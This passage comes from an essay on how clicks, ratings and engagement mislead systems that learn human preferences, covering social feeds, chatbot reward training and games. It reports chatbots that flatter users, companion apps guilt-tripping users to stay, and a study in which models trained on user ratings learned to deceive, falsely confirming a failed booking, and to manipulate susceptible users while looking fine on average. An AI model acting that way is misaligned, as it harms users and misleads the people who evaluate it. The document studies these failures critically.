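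Milli and colleagues also used people's answers to simulate a feed, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of their twenty or so. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Part of the reason may be that the engagement ranking had picked half of the pool, and people might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without the feed tilting further towards the reader's own side. Both simulated feeds only reorder tweets from one moment, so nobody has used either over time.

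A later study suggests that the problem lies partly in which kinds of engagement a platform counts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to label posts with 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these with the values each user said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.30). But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated slightly negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

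Likes and reposts correlated with people's values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was −0.07. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they dislike and so are shown more of them. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on personal engagement come from only 149 people. Values are also an imperfect guide to what people want to read, since someone who values kindness may still enjoy a good argument. But if Epstein and colleagues are right, a platform could bring its feed closer to what people endorse by giving replies less weight.

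### How much scrolling people would rather not do

A feed can show a man the posts he likes and still keep him longer than he wants. To measure this, a learner could let people commit to limits in advance, as the casino could with its regulars a week before their visit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran such a test with about 2,000 American adults in 2020 (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

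The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit once they reached it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and still had them in the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they fully endorsed their scrolling.

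The researchers offered another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, it stayed 19 minutes a day below the control group's for three weeks and 12 minutes below for the next three. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using an app today increases the desire to use it later.

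Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because lapses also strengthen the habit, which would weaken in the long run without them. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to incentives and how quickly habits fade. It also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If some remained, the estimate would be higher. Their surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

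Individuals differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A platform that subtracted 31 percent from everyone's time would be wrong about both groups.

People can also overuse an app and still benefit greatly from it. The brief puts the annual loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion across American social media users, while estimates of the benefit to users from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Paying people to cut down improved their overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, but had no detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The experiment took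 place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms, so the share could be different now.

### Asking people what they want

If clicks are a misleading guide to what readers want, a platform could ask them directly, but people may describe the reader they would like to be. A man who ticks "more science, less gossip" may sincerely admire people who read about science, yet scroll past every science article himself.

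In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this kind of self-flattery by asking participants to put together a feed for an invented person rather than their own ideal feed. The participants were 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They chose higher-quality posts than an engagement-maximising feed contained, and thought the result more satisfying. But people may pick worthier reading for somebody else than they would enjoy themselves. Kim and colleagues also left out the four people who showed no gap between what they said and did, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

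The answer also depends on how users are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built custom feeds for users of the social network Bluesky, some from descriptions the users had written themselves and others from an interview that led them through gaps and awkward cases in what they had asked for. People significantly preferred the feeds from the interviews, which suggests that their first descriptions had left out things they cared about.

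*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent field experiment on alternative rankings, which used the researchers' criteria rather than each user's own. For six months around the 2024 American election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers. Five versions promoted content such as constructive posts, posts that would appeal to both parties, or reliable news, and a control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

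Pooling the five versions, Stray and colleagues found that hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so improving a feed by another standard doesn't always reduce engagement. Participants' well-being didn't detectably change, but they reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms, so a feed that is better for public debate may be a little less pleasant to read. Nobody seems to have run an experiment of this size and length that ranked each person's feed by their own stated preferences.

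Platforms already use some surveys. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that many of these platforms predict how users would answer survey questions about a post. The experts also agreed that including these predictions in the ranking can make users more likely to stay. But survey answers are scarce, so rankings still rely mostly on engagement.

Remedies can also change what the algorithm learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform, where a campaign meant to promote social good made the platform more engaging. The recommender had learned from how people responded to the campaign, and the effect continued after the campaign ended. Someone who adds a reminder to take a break, or a row of worthier videos, should therefore check some months later whether the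 resulting clicks have changed the ranking.

### Counting the people who come back

Return visits look like better evidence than time spent that people value an app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so someone who keeps coming back must expect to gain from it. Counting visitors can therefore reveal a change that the length of visits would hide.

Suppose that v̄ is still 2 and q is 0.8, but readers differ in W, the value of their alternatives, which is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. When p is zero, everyone visits and reads 5 posts on average. When p rises to 0.8, visitors read 9 posts on average, but readers whose alternatives are worth more than about 1.1 stay away, so only 61 percent visit. Total reading still rises by a tenth. Only the drop in visitors shows that something has gone wrong, and we can learn little from it about the readers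 who remain, because a reader who gains almost nothing from each visit returns as reliably as one who gains a lot.

Platforms have moved in this direction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, now tries to predict which recommendations will bring people back. The researchers studied people who had used the site on at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked at what these people did just before becoming regular users. Those who saved images and explored a subject in depth were more likely to become regular users. After the researchers accounted for how much people had seen, those who skimmed many subjects were less likely to. The researchers used such findings to design three additions to the ranking of the main feed.

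| What the ranking rewards or penalises | Change in visits with at least one meaningful action | Change in total time spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards posts that lead to downloads or screenshots later in the visit | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalises posts that people open and abandon within a second or less, without doing anything further | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Rewards engagement with subjects outside a person's established interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

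This is a better measure than clicks. It penalises misleading pictures that people open and immediately close, and with that penalty in place, users hid and reported fewer posts. Saving a picture of a bookshelf to build later also looks more like a decision by system 2 than scrolling does. But Wang and colleagues still infer value entirely from behaviour, and they count longer visits as a success. They report that people return sooner after longer visits, with a median time to return about 2.2 hours shorter after visits of more than five minutes than after briefer ones. They interpret this as part of how deeper engagement leads to long-term use, but they note that it doesn't establish cause, and a strengthening habit would produce the same pattern.

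When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use an app less for three weeks, those people kept using it less for weeks afterwards, which suggests that habit does bring people back. As the researchers point out, a habit can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user, like getting to know which accounts are worth following. It does harm when it builds on lapses of self-control.

Some return visits also begin with a prompt. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when people come across a platform's content elsewhere, they have no chance to use system 2 to decline it. A notification can have a similar effect. Pinterest has also applied its new rewards to notifications, which raised the number of weekly users by about 0.11 percent. A visit prompted by a notification is weaker evidence of endorsement than one that starts when a man remembers that he wanted to build a bookshelf.

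He may also come back because his friends are there. If they arrange their football games in a group on the app, he will open it every day even if he dislikes everything else in the feed. His friends may be there only because he is. The platform could ask him whether he would prefer the whole group to move somewhere else. It can't learn this from his return visits, because he has only ever had the choice of leaving by himself.

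### What clicks get right

The man on the train may have opened the app to be amused for twenty minutes, perhaps by suspense, gossip or a stranger's mishap. Amusement is a good thing to want even though he has nothing to show for it afterwards, but much of the criticism of engagement assumes that people ought to want something more serious. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, about 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better.

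Clicks also let a platform find things people would never have thought to ask for. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a uniform bestseller list, although some gained much more than others. *Bonsai* (2025), which describes a system that builds feeds from people's written intentions, acknowledges that ranking by engagement can make apps feel enjoyable and relevant.

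There is a fair objection to letting stated preferences overrule clicks. If the reader says he wants foreign news but reads jokes every evening, someone who replaces the jokes with foreign news is choosing between his two preferences, and may be choosing the one that sounds better in a survey. He might also stop opening the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a host serving chips, they think that the guest is better off with some chips than with none, and that the host's difficulty is knowing when to stop refilling the bowl.

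Voluntary limits avoid some of this paternalism, because people who are happy with their use can ignore them. They are blunt, as *Bonsai* points out, since they restrict how much people use an app without changing what they see there. But a learner could get information from them that it can't get from clicks. If the man sets a limit of twenty minutes and spends all twenty on jokes, the platform has good evidence that he wants the jokes and wants to stop after twenty minutes. It could keep ranking jokes highly for him and stop counting time beyond the limit as a success.

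## The chatbot user whose messages and ratings train the model

A chatbot writes each reply for the person who will read it, whereas a feed selects from posts that other people have written. If training rewards replies that please the user or keep her talking, the model can learn to write such replies.

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan for a café and asks what it thinks. The chatbot could reply that the rent will leave no profit, or that the plan is inspired and she has a gift for this. The developer wants to train the model to give the better reply, and has three ways to find out which reply is better.

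### Three kinds of reaction

The developer can record what a user does after reading a reply, such as how many more messages she sends and whether she comes back the next day. It can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Or it can pay someone else to read two replies side by side, with written guidelines and time to think.

| Signal | Enjoyment it can let in | What else can raise it |
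| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages sent, conversation length, return visits | Amusement, suspense, company, being admired | Habit, an urge to continue without much pleasure, or a bad answer that she has to ask about three times |
| Thumbs-up | Whatever feels good on first reading, including jokes, praise and agreement | Relief at an answer that looks right, before she has tried it |
| A paid rater's comparison | The pleasure of a fluent or funny reply, and of seeing one's own opinions confirmed | Length, confident wording, or a mistake that the rater misses |

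Compulsive use distorts ratings less than it distorts conversation length, because a user who can't stop chatting can still press thumbs-down. But she rates the reply within seconds, months before she finds out about the rent.

The paid rater isn't opening a café, so she gets little pleasure from praise for the plan. Comparisons by paid raters still reward some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, and that they sometimes preferred well-written flattery to a correct answer. In the preference data the paper analysed, the raters had held the conversations themselves, so the views that the replies matched may have been their own.

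### What Chai rewarded

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on its users' reactions. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, and raters may struggle to judge which of two replies is more engaging. The researchers instead relied on users' reactions, assuming that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often.

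They tried three rules for labelling a reply as good or bad.

| Label | A reply counts as good if | A reply counts as bad if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuation | The user sent at least K more messages after it | It was among the last K replies of the conversation |
| Retry | The user accepted it | The user pressed a button to get a different reply |
| Stars | The user gave it at least a set number of stars out of four | The user gave it fewer |

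The reward model, a version of the small language model GPT-2, took the end of a conversation as input and predicted the label of the latest reply. The chatbot itself stayed the same. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

Selection alone can change a chatbot's behaviour considerably. Suppose 25 percent of its drafts flatter the user, and the reward model always scores flattery highest. If the user receives the highest-scoring of four drafts, 68 percent of the replies she sees will be flattering, since the chance that at least one draft flatters is 1 − 0.75⁴. With sixteen drafts, it would be 99 percent.

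Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models for thirty days, each on a separate group of new users, and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model. Retention is the share of new users still chatting on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies the user retried | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
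| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users stayed without a reward model, about 130 would stay with the third one.

The continuation label lengthened conversations most but raised retention least. The retry label raised retention twice as much while hardly lengthening conversations. The two retention figures have stated margins of about 4.5 points each. If those are standard errors, the gap between the figures is about two standard errors and could still be partly due to chance. All three models reduced retries by about the same amount, so fewer unsatisfactory replies can't explain the gap.

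The difference may be that pressing retry is a deliberate complaint about one reply, while a conversation can continue for many reasons. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a reader with inconsistent preferences, pressing retry seems to come more from the reflective system. Whatever the explanation, a company that tracked only conversation length would have picked the label that was worst at bringing people back.

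Retries are also ambiguous. A man writing a story with a chatbot may ask for five versions of the dragon's entrance because he enjoys seeing them, but a label that treats each retry as a rejection marks the first four as failures.

The continuation label counts every ending as a failure. If a character says "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow" and the user goes to bed happy, the reply gets the same label as one that bored her, while a cliffhanger that keeps her up gets the good label. Companion chatbots often try to stop people from leaving, although nobody has shown that labels like this are the reason. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, including Chai. In more than a third of them, the chatbot used guilt, a teasing hint or some other ploy to keep the user there. In experiments, these ploys increased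 engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and the researchers traced the increase to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3 percent shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6 percent shorter.

Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the reward model's gain in conversation length. The gain was still growing at 24 million examples, when conversations were about 50 percent longer than without a reward model. But more data only helps the model predict the label, so if the label counts a happy goodbye as a failure, the model will learn to avoid happy goodbyes more reliably.

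Star ratings, the most direct evidence of what users thought, were of limited use. The app requested them for 5 percent of replies, and 84 percent of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no detectable effect on conversation length. Models trained to predict replies with at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9 to 10 percent, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the best ones.

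### The ChatGPT update that flattered

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once, which measure whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company considers these clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes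 favour agreeable replies.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores the reply about the rent 1 point above the flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points below. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, then

lead of the honest reply = (1 − w) − 1.5w = 1 − 2.5w

The honest reply stays ahead until w reaches 0.4. Three changes that each move 0.15 of the weight towards pleasing the user would look harmless one at a time, but together they would put the flattering reply ahead.

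OpenAI gives a similar explanation, which it called an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The changes besides the thumbs signal concerned memory and fresher data, and the company had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse. It didn't report a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed.

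The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

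The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and usage. The update had been trained partly to earn more thumbs-up, so a good thumbs rating showed that the training had worked, but not whether people were getting better help or more praise. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on these measures.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Fully restoring the earlier version took about another day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI also promised to change its training techniques. In its later account, the company commits to testing for sycophancy before a release, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and blocking a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also plans to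 let volunteers try certain updates early. The commitments don't include giving up thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company says that user feedback remains critical and that interpreting it correctly is its own responsibility.

### Training on simulated users

Training a model on vulnerable people to find out how far this can go would be unethical. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users instead. Language models played people who wanted emotional support, help with a booking or advice on a decision, and training rewarded the chatbot for replies that these users rated highly.

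The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a user that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Another encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

When only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Adding safety training, or a second model to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but backfired in others by making the manipulation subtler.

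The simulated users were built to reward certain behaviour, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward it. But they show that a model can find such people if they exist, and that its average behaviour may still look fine.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, use a simulated user for a different purpose. Their system recommends items rather than writing replies, but the problem it addresses also arises with chatbots. Records show how a person reacted to the item she saw, but not how she would have reacted to a different one at the same moment.

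Li and colleagues trained a language model on records from a Chinese short-video platform to predict a user's likes, shares, dislikes and comments from her history. A recommender then proposes several items for one user at one point in her history, this simulated user predicts her reaction to each, and training favours the items with the best predicted reactions. In their experiments, the reward was a predicted rating from 1 to 5. A recommender with 1.7 billion parameters matched or beat much larger general-purpose models at picking the item a user preferred.

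Comparing options at the same moment removes one source of confusion, but the simulator can predict only the kinds of reaction in its training data. A simulated café owner built from likes and comments might give a thumbs-up to the word "inspired", and those records would not show what the real owner thought a year later.

### What flattery does to the person who gets it

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice. The models approved of what the user had done 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

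They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

A developer who looked at ratings or at users' intentions to return would therefore have chosen the chatbot that made people less willing to make up with the other person. The experiments measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, and some of these may have faded. Some participants had presumably been in the right and had nothing to apologise for, but the chatbot's approval wasn't evidence of that, because it would have approved either way.

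Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, found similar results for political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and short conversations with the agreeable ones made them more extreme in their views and more certain of them. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so asking them whether a chatbot was fair would not have exposed the problem.

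The researchers also separated two components of sycophancy. One-sided facts accounted for the shift in people's views, while validation, such as telling people that their opinion made sense, accounted for their enjoyment. A chatbot might therefore be able to keep much of the warmth people like and still give them the facts on both sides.

### When model judges miss what people enjoy

Developers often use language models as judges because they cost much less than people. A model judge has no personal stake in the answer, but it can overlook what people enjoy. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, where readers vote on answers. Because answers to popular questions get more votes, the researchers compared each answer only with others to the same question and sorted them into four levels of engagement.

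They then asked models from four families to write answers aimed at each level. To attract more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers, engagement rose with emotional appeal and vivid expression, and fell slightly with explicit logic. A formula fitted to the AI-written answers predicted the intended level of other AI-written answers almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95), but it did not predict the level of real answers (−0.07).

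Model judges also did badly when they had to rank real answers to the same question.

| Who or what did the ranking | Average rank correlation with votes | How often it put the most-voted answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 0.00 | 25% |
| Claude | 0.18 | 16% |
| Llama | 0.00 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | −0.08 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | −0.13 | 14% |
| A formula based on logic, emotion and expression, fitted to real answers | 0.36 | 44% |

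Three of the judges had median correlations that are impossible with four distinct ranks, so ties may explain part of the low scores in the last column. Even so, a developer who used these judges to select entertaining answers would have done about as well by picking at random.

The judges may still have been right about quality. Zhang and colleagues warn that votes are signals of engagement on a platform and don't directly measure what people prefer, because exposure, traffic and timing all affect them. Comparing answers to the same question removes some of these effects, but an answer posted earlier has still had longer to collect votes. A reader may also vote for a story that moved her but follow the advice in a dull answer below it.

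When the researchers asked 100 people to compare answers directly, the AI did much better. In 60 percent of comparisons, participants said they would rather like or endorse the AI-written answer than a matched real one, although in 93 percent they thought the real one seemed more human. Rewriting the AI's over-explained passages raised the 60 percent to 67 percent, but the margins of error overlap. Participants answered both questions on the same screen, so one answer may have influenced the other.

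A chatbot trained on votes might therefore learn to tell moving stories, while one trained on side-by-side comparisons might keep giving numbered steps. A user with a leaking boiler needs the steps, but one who asks what it is like to move abroad alone may want a story, which a judge that favors explicit reasoning would score lower.

### Whether flattery is a pleasure in the process

The café owner enjoys being told that her plan is inspired. She feels this pleasure while she reads, and she would feel it even if the café never opened, so it fits the definition of process utility. But she asked for an opinion of the plan, and a chatbot that praises every plan hasn't given her one.

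The café owner's pleasure probably also depends on believing the praise. A lottery buyer can enjoy her daydream even when she knows the odds, but the café owner would lose most of her pleasure in the compliment if she learned that the chatbot calls nine plans in ten inspired. She is more like a climber who wants real danger and doesn't know there is a net. A developer could test this by telling users how often the model praises people and asking whether they still want it to.

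The user may have given the flattering reply a thumbs-up because she thought it was accurate, rather than because she enjoyed it. In that case she was judging the outcome and got it wrong. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted them more, may have been doing the same. Asking her again after she has shown the plan to an accountant would correct this mistake. It would also help distinguish her from someone who valued the encouragement and would give the reply another thumbs-up.

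Some users knowingly ask a chatbot for praise because they want to enjoy hearing it. A man who has to give a wedding speech in an hour may ask a chatbot to tell him his speech is wonderful. He knows the chatbot will do as he asks, but it is too late to rewrite the speech and he wants to walk in feeling brave. He is asking for enjoyment of the process, and there is no reason to withhold it.

### Company and fun

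Some users come to a chatbot for enjoyment, so training models to avoid pleasing people would be a poor response to these problems. Irvine and colleagues argue that social chatbots exist to entertain, so entertainment is the right thing to measure. A man who spends an hour bantering with a chatbot playing a pirate captain wants the banter, much as someone playing interactive fiction may want the story more than any particular ending. A learner that discarded every signal of enjoyment would have no way to learn what he wants.

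A chatbot's company can also be valuable. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did.

A system learning human values therefore needs information about why each person is using the chatbot. Chai's users reveal some of this when they choose a character to talk to, such as a pirate. ChatGPT's users type business plans, jokes and confessions into the same text box, and OpenAI concluded in 2025 that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who then used it each week. A developer could weight the signals by the kind of request. It could treat a laugh and a thumbs-up as good evidence about a joke, but rely on a rater who knows something about cafés to judge a café's business plan.

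Conversation length is a poor guide to what people want, even when they come for company. A lonely man might endorse every evening he spends with a chatbot and still want friends more. If the chatbot helped him make friends, he might send it fewer messages, and a reward based on messages would then fall. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and it listed emotional over-reliance among its concerns.

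### How developers describe the target

OpenAI publishes its aims in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update in 2025, so a written rule wasn't enough to prevent it. The version published that October (OpenAI, 2025) aimed for models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers.

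In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version lets users explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. The model can therefore give the wedding guest the praise he asked for, but it should tell the café owner about the rent, because the owner sounded hopeful but didn't ask for encouragement.

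The Spec also comes close to making endorsed preferences the target. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, and that one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should instead consider how a person might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and raise the matter with her. If she is about to send an angry email, it can mention that she might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her regret as her decision.

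Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's new Spec much like the old one, and complains that many of its new examples are too easy to show a model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI describes the material it dropped as style guidance, and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. This allows fun and warmth, but it may also bring back flattery if a model that learns to sound encouraging starts leaving out bad news.

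Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We go back to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to.

The models don't fully meet these targets yet. Before the October 2026 revision, OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Spec. That score covers many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the models flatter people. A tester could check for flattery by submitting the café plan twice, once as a woman who says she has dreamed of this for years and once as a man deciding whether to lend her the money. The replies might differ in tone, but both should mention the rent.

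## The game player who wants to play

A chatbot trained on messages and thumbs-up ratings can give too much weight to what people enjoy. An assistant that infers someone's goal and achieves it for them can give enjoyment too little weight, because it may identify the goal correctly but miss that the person wanted to pursue it themselves.

This mistake is easy to make with games because people work hard in them for things they otherwise don't care about. Suits (1978), in *The Grasshopper*, defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A marathon runner is trying to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there. A basketball player wants the ball to go through the hoop during a game, but has no interest in using a ladder to put it through afterward.

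Suits also gave a longer definition. A game has a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball passing through a hoop. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and players accept the rules only because they make the activity possible. Winning means reaching the goal within the rules. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, Suits adds that a player's goal of taking part isn't, strictly speaking, part of the game. A learner that observes only the play will therefore see someone trying to win, and may never infer why she chose to play.

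### Playing to win and playing to struggle

In *Games and the art of agency*, Nguyen distinguishes two motives for playing games. In achievement play, a person wants to win, either for its own sake or for the money or honour that follows. In striving play, she adopts the goal of winning so that she can experience the struggle. One person can do both, like a poker player who wants the money and also loves the contest.

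Nguyen took up racquetball with a spouse of about equal skill. Suppose a professional offered free lessons to Nguyen alone. Someone who wanted to win as often as possible would accept, but Nguyen could sensibly refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided and dull. Nguyen tries wholeheartedly to win during a game, so an observer could distinguish Nguyen from that other player only by a decision made off the court.

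Striving play isn't quite the same as process utility. Nguyen played racquetball partly for the health benefits of exercise, which are an outcome. A man might do crosswords to keep his mind sharp without enjoying them much. An assistant that did them for him would still defeat his purpose, because the benefit comes from his own effort.

### The assistant that finishes the crossword

Suppose a woman does a crossword on her tablet while an assistant watches. She fills in the grid, and when two answers clash, she deletes the wrong one and tries again. The assistant infers that she values correct squares. When she has solved 20 of the 30 clues, it fills in the other ten answers in under a second, which helps her according to the reward it inferred.

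The assistant wouldn't correct its mistake by watching her do a hundred more crosswords in the same way. She fills squares by solving clues, so she would type the same letters whether she loved full grids or loved solving. The assistant needs to see her in situations where she could get a full grid without solving the clues, or solve clues without filling a grid.

| What the assistant sees | What she would do if she wanted only a full grid | What else could explain it |
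| --- | --- | --- |
| She declines a hint | Take the hint | She thinks hints cost money |
| She picks Saturday's hard puzzle over Monday's easy one | Pick Monday's | She has already done Monday's |
| She never opens the answer key | Copy out the answers | She doesn't know there is a key |

The other explanations are easy to check. The assistant can tell her that hints are free, offer her two puzzles she hasn't seen, and show her where the key is.

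Suppose it does this, then offers her a free hint on each of 50 clues, and she declines 45 times. The logistic formula then puts declining a hint 2.20 points above accepting one. A hint would have put the same word in the same squares as solving the clue, so the value of a full grid can't explain the difference. If nothing about the hints themselves bothers her, solving a clue is worth 2.20 points more to her than being given the answer, even counting the time it takes. By this estimate, having the last ten answers filled in left her 22 points worse off, assuming she would have solved them all.

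If she accepted each of the five hints after ten minutes without progress, she wants help when she is stuck. That fits Nguyen's account, in which struggling can be enjoyable because a player's abilities are only just enough for the task. An assistant that understood this might offer her one letter after ten minutes and otherwise keep quiet.

Replacing the reward for correct squares with a reward for minutes spent solving would be a mistake. An assistant trained on minutes might swap in harder clues whenever the woman got close to finishing, but she wants to solve the last clue, even though solving it ends her fun. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and kept giving him money so that the game wouldn't end. Nguyen thinks the boy missed that players have to treat winning almost as an end in itself while they play.

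She might also be an achievement player who wants to have solved a hundred Saturday puzzles unaided. She would decline hints, choose hard puzzles and ignore the answer key, just as a striving player would. Either way, the assistant should not fill in the grid for her. Her motive would matter if the assistant were deciding whether to offer her a course in solving cryptic clues. Refusing the course would suggest that she plays for the struggle. Accepting it would be weaker evidence that she plays for achievement than in the racquetball case, because a striving player could take the course and move on to harder crosswords.

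### Choices in a branching story

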